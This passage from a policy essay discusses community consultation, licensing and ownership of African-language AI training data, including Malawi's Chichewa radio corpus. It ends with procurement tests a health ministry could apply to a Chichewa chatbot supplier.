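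Funders tend to be firmest about open release. An earlier European programme, Microsoft's *LINGUA Open Call*, accepted only applicants who committed to fully open licences. One grant scheme for African languages, reported in Prime Progress' *African languages study grants now open*, requires open-source outputs and also looks for a record of community engagement. Funders can easily verify open release by downloading the data, but someone has to judge whether a partnership is meaningful.

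Open-data requirements can take control away from the people who made the data. Contributors who wanted to charge foreign companies, as the Esethu licence does, probably could not accept a grant that required a fully open licence. IGF's *New Data Governance Models for African NLP Ecosystmes* (2025) records a forum session on this problem, where the organisers reported that attitudes among language communities towards giving data away under CC0 had changed.

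Funders and AI companies have since made a joint pledge that contains the same tension. The pledge had 60 initial signatories in September 2026, according to the Gates Foundation's *Global organizations announce five-year goal to help more than 3 billion people* (2026). They include Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, as well as Masakhane and Lelapa, which helped to create the Esethu licence. The text, in the Gates Foundation's *Ensuring AI speaks everyone's language*, supports consent, local ownership and data sovereignty, and also calls for non-proprietary data "open to every builder". It does not settle what happens when a community's idea of ownership includes refusing some builders. The signatories promise to report on their progress, but the pledge includes no outside check.

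### Seven thousand hours of Chichewa radio

The World Bank is leading a project in Malawi, with Gates Foundation money, to build a library of Chichewa text and speech for training AI models. Chichewa has more than 20 million speakers. By June 2026, the project had collected about 7,000 hours of audio from radio programmes (Nation Online, *World Bank picks Malawi for first local language AI project*, 2026), seven times as much as Te Hiku's Māori archive holds.

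The sources suit Malawi because its broadcasters use the language as Malawians speak it. The planned tools include chatbots for small farmers, but the partners are mainly institutions. MUBAS's *Innovative Discussion on AI and Language Access in Malawi* (2025), an event notice from a Malawian university, names publishers, media houses and the National Statistical Office. Nyasa Times' *Malawi Set for AI Breakthrough* (2026) adds that the publisher of *The Nation* is contributing text.

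The event was a 90-minute workshop in November 2025. The agenda set aside half an hour for the project team to present, 15 minutes for the audience to ask questions, and another half-hour for the team to ask the audience questions. This was consultation at most, and it was limited to people who could attend a university event on a Tuesday morning.

ITWeb Africa's *Malawi develops Chichewa AI models* calls the project a "data trust" that uses licensed content, and the university's notice mentions "sustainable national stewardship". Both terms suggest that Malawians will control the library, but the announcements do not state who will own it, who can refuse a use of it, whether it will be open or what annotators will earn. A licence from a radio station covers only the station's rights, not those of farmers who phoned in to its programmes.

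Another Chichewa project involved local people in choosing the categories. The University of Malawi's *UNIMA Joins Global Partners to Develop AI-Powered Emergency Reporting Platform* describes a June 2026 workshop for a system that will let people report emergencies by phone. Traditional leaders, faith groups, disability organisations and others from the city of Zomba listed and ranked the kinds of emergency the system should recognise. It was a single workshop in one city, but the developers could still change the categories afterwards.

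### Should participation be compulsory?

The best argument for requiring developers to consult people is that those who do so voluntarily would no longer be at a competitive disadvantage. Consultation costs money, and data firms that pay fairly already lose contracts to cheaper rivals. An opinion piece in International Policy Digest urges development banks to require community oversight, along with open licences and quality standards, and argues that they can afford to. By its figures, India's Bhashini programme spent $6–7 million on datasets in 22 languages, while the World Bank committed about $350 million to Ethiopia's digital identity system alone.

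If a rule required companies to hold meetings with communities, there is a risk that they would do only what an inspector could count. As with the planning workshops that some cities require, they could hold the meetings, ignore what people say, and might still win public acceptance. In *An Introspective Look at the African AI Landscape*, Nigatu (2026) reflects on a workshop at an African AI conference and calls it "borderline theatrical" to treat merely including African languages in a large data collection as inclusion. Nigatu wants community members to share in the economic returns and in the values that guide the research, and a rule about meetings would not provide either.

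Requiring consultation for every project would also burden the wrong people. A volunteer group that labels place names in its own language would have to document that it had consulted its own members. In a language with few speakers, every developer would approach the same few people.

A duty to consult therefore makes most sense for systems that people can't avoid, such as software that helps decide asylum claims. The regulator, not the company, should decide when the duty applies, which would close the gap in NIST's wording. The duty should also include responding to people's requests and giving reasons for each refusal.

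### Tests for a regulator or buyer

Suppose Malawi's health ministry wants to buy a Chichewa chatbot that answers patients' questions. It could test the supplier's claims before paying:

| Demand | Test | The supplier fails if |
|---|---|---|
| Suitability | Local nurses judge its answers to 400 real questions from each district, which the supplier has never seen | Errors exceed a limit that the ministry set beforehand, in any district |
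| Documentation | The ministry picks 50 labelled items and asks for every annotator's label, the guidelines, and the annotators' dialects and hourly pay | It can't produce these records |
| Participation | The ministry compares the date of the consultation with the date when the supplier fixed its categories | The consultation came afterwards |
| Participation | The ministry reads the supplier's answers to participants' requests, then phones ten participants of its own choosing | They don't recognise the account |
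| Participation | A separate group of patients and nurses lists possible harms without seeing the supplier's list | They name many serious harms that the supplier missed |

With 400 questions and an error rate of about 10%, the ministry would know each district's rate to within roughly three percentage points. A smaller sample could easily miss a district where the chatbot misunderstands the local dialect.

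Comparing the two lists of harms also gives a rough estimate of how many both groups missed. If the supplier's list has 30 harms and the separate group names 20, of which 15 are already on the supplier's list, then the supplier found three quarters of the harms the group named and may have found about three quarters of all harms. The total would then be about 40, and the supplier's list would be missing about ten, including about five that the group missed too. The true total is probably higher, because patients and nurses from similar backgrounds tend to overlook the same things.

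Before letting the supplier advertise the chatbot as community-approved, the ministry should also ask whether anyone outside the company could have stopped or delayed its release.

A buyer can write all of this into a contract without waiting for a new law, and hold back the final payment until the supplier passes. Funders could do the same with the last instalment of a grant. The phone calls would cost very little, and a supplier would find them hard to fake if the ministry insisted on the full attendance list and chose whom to call.
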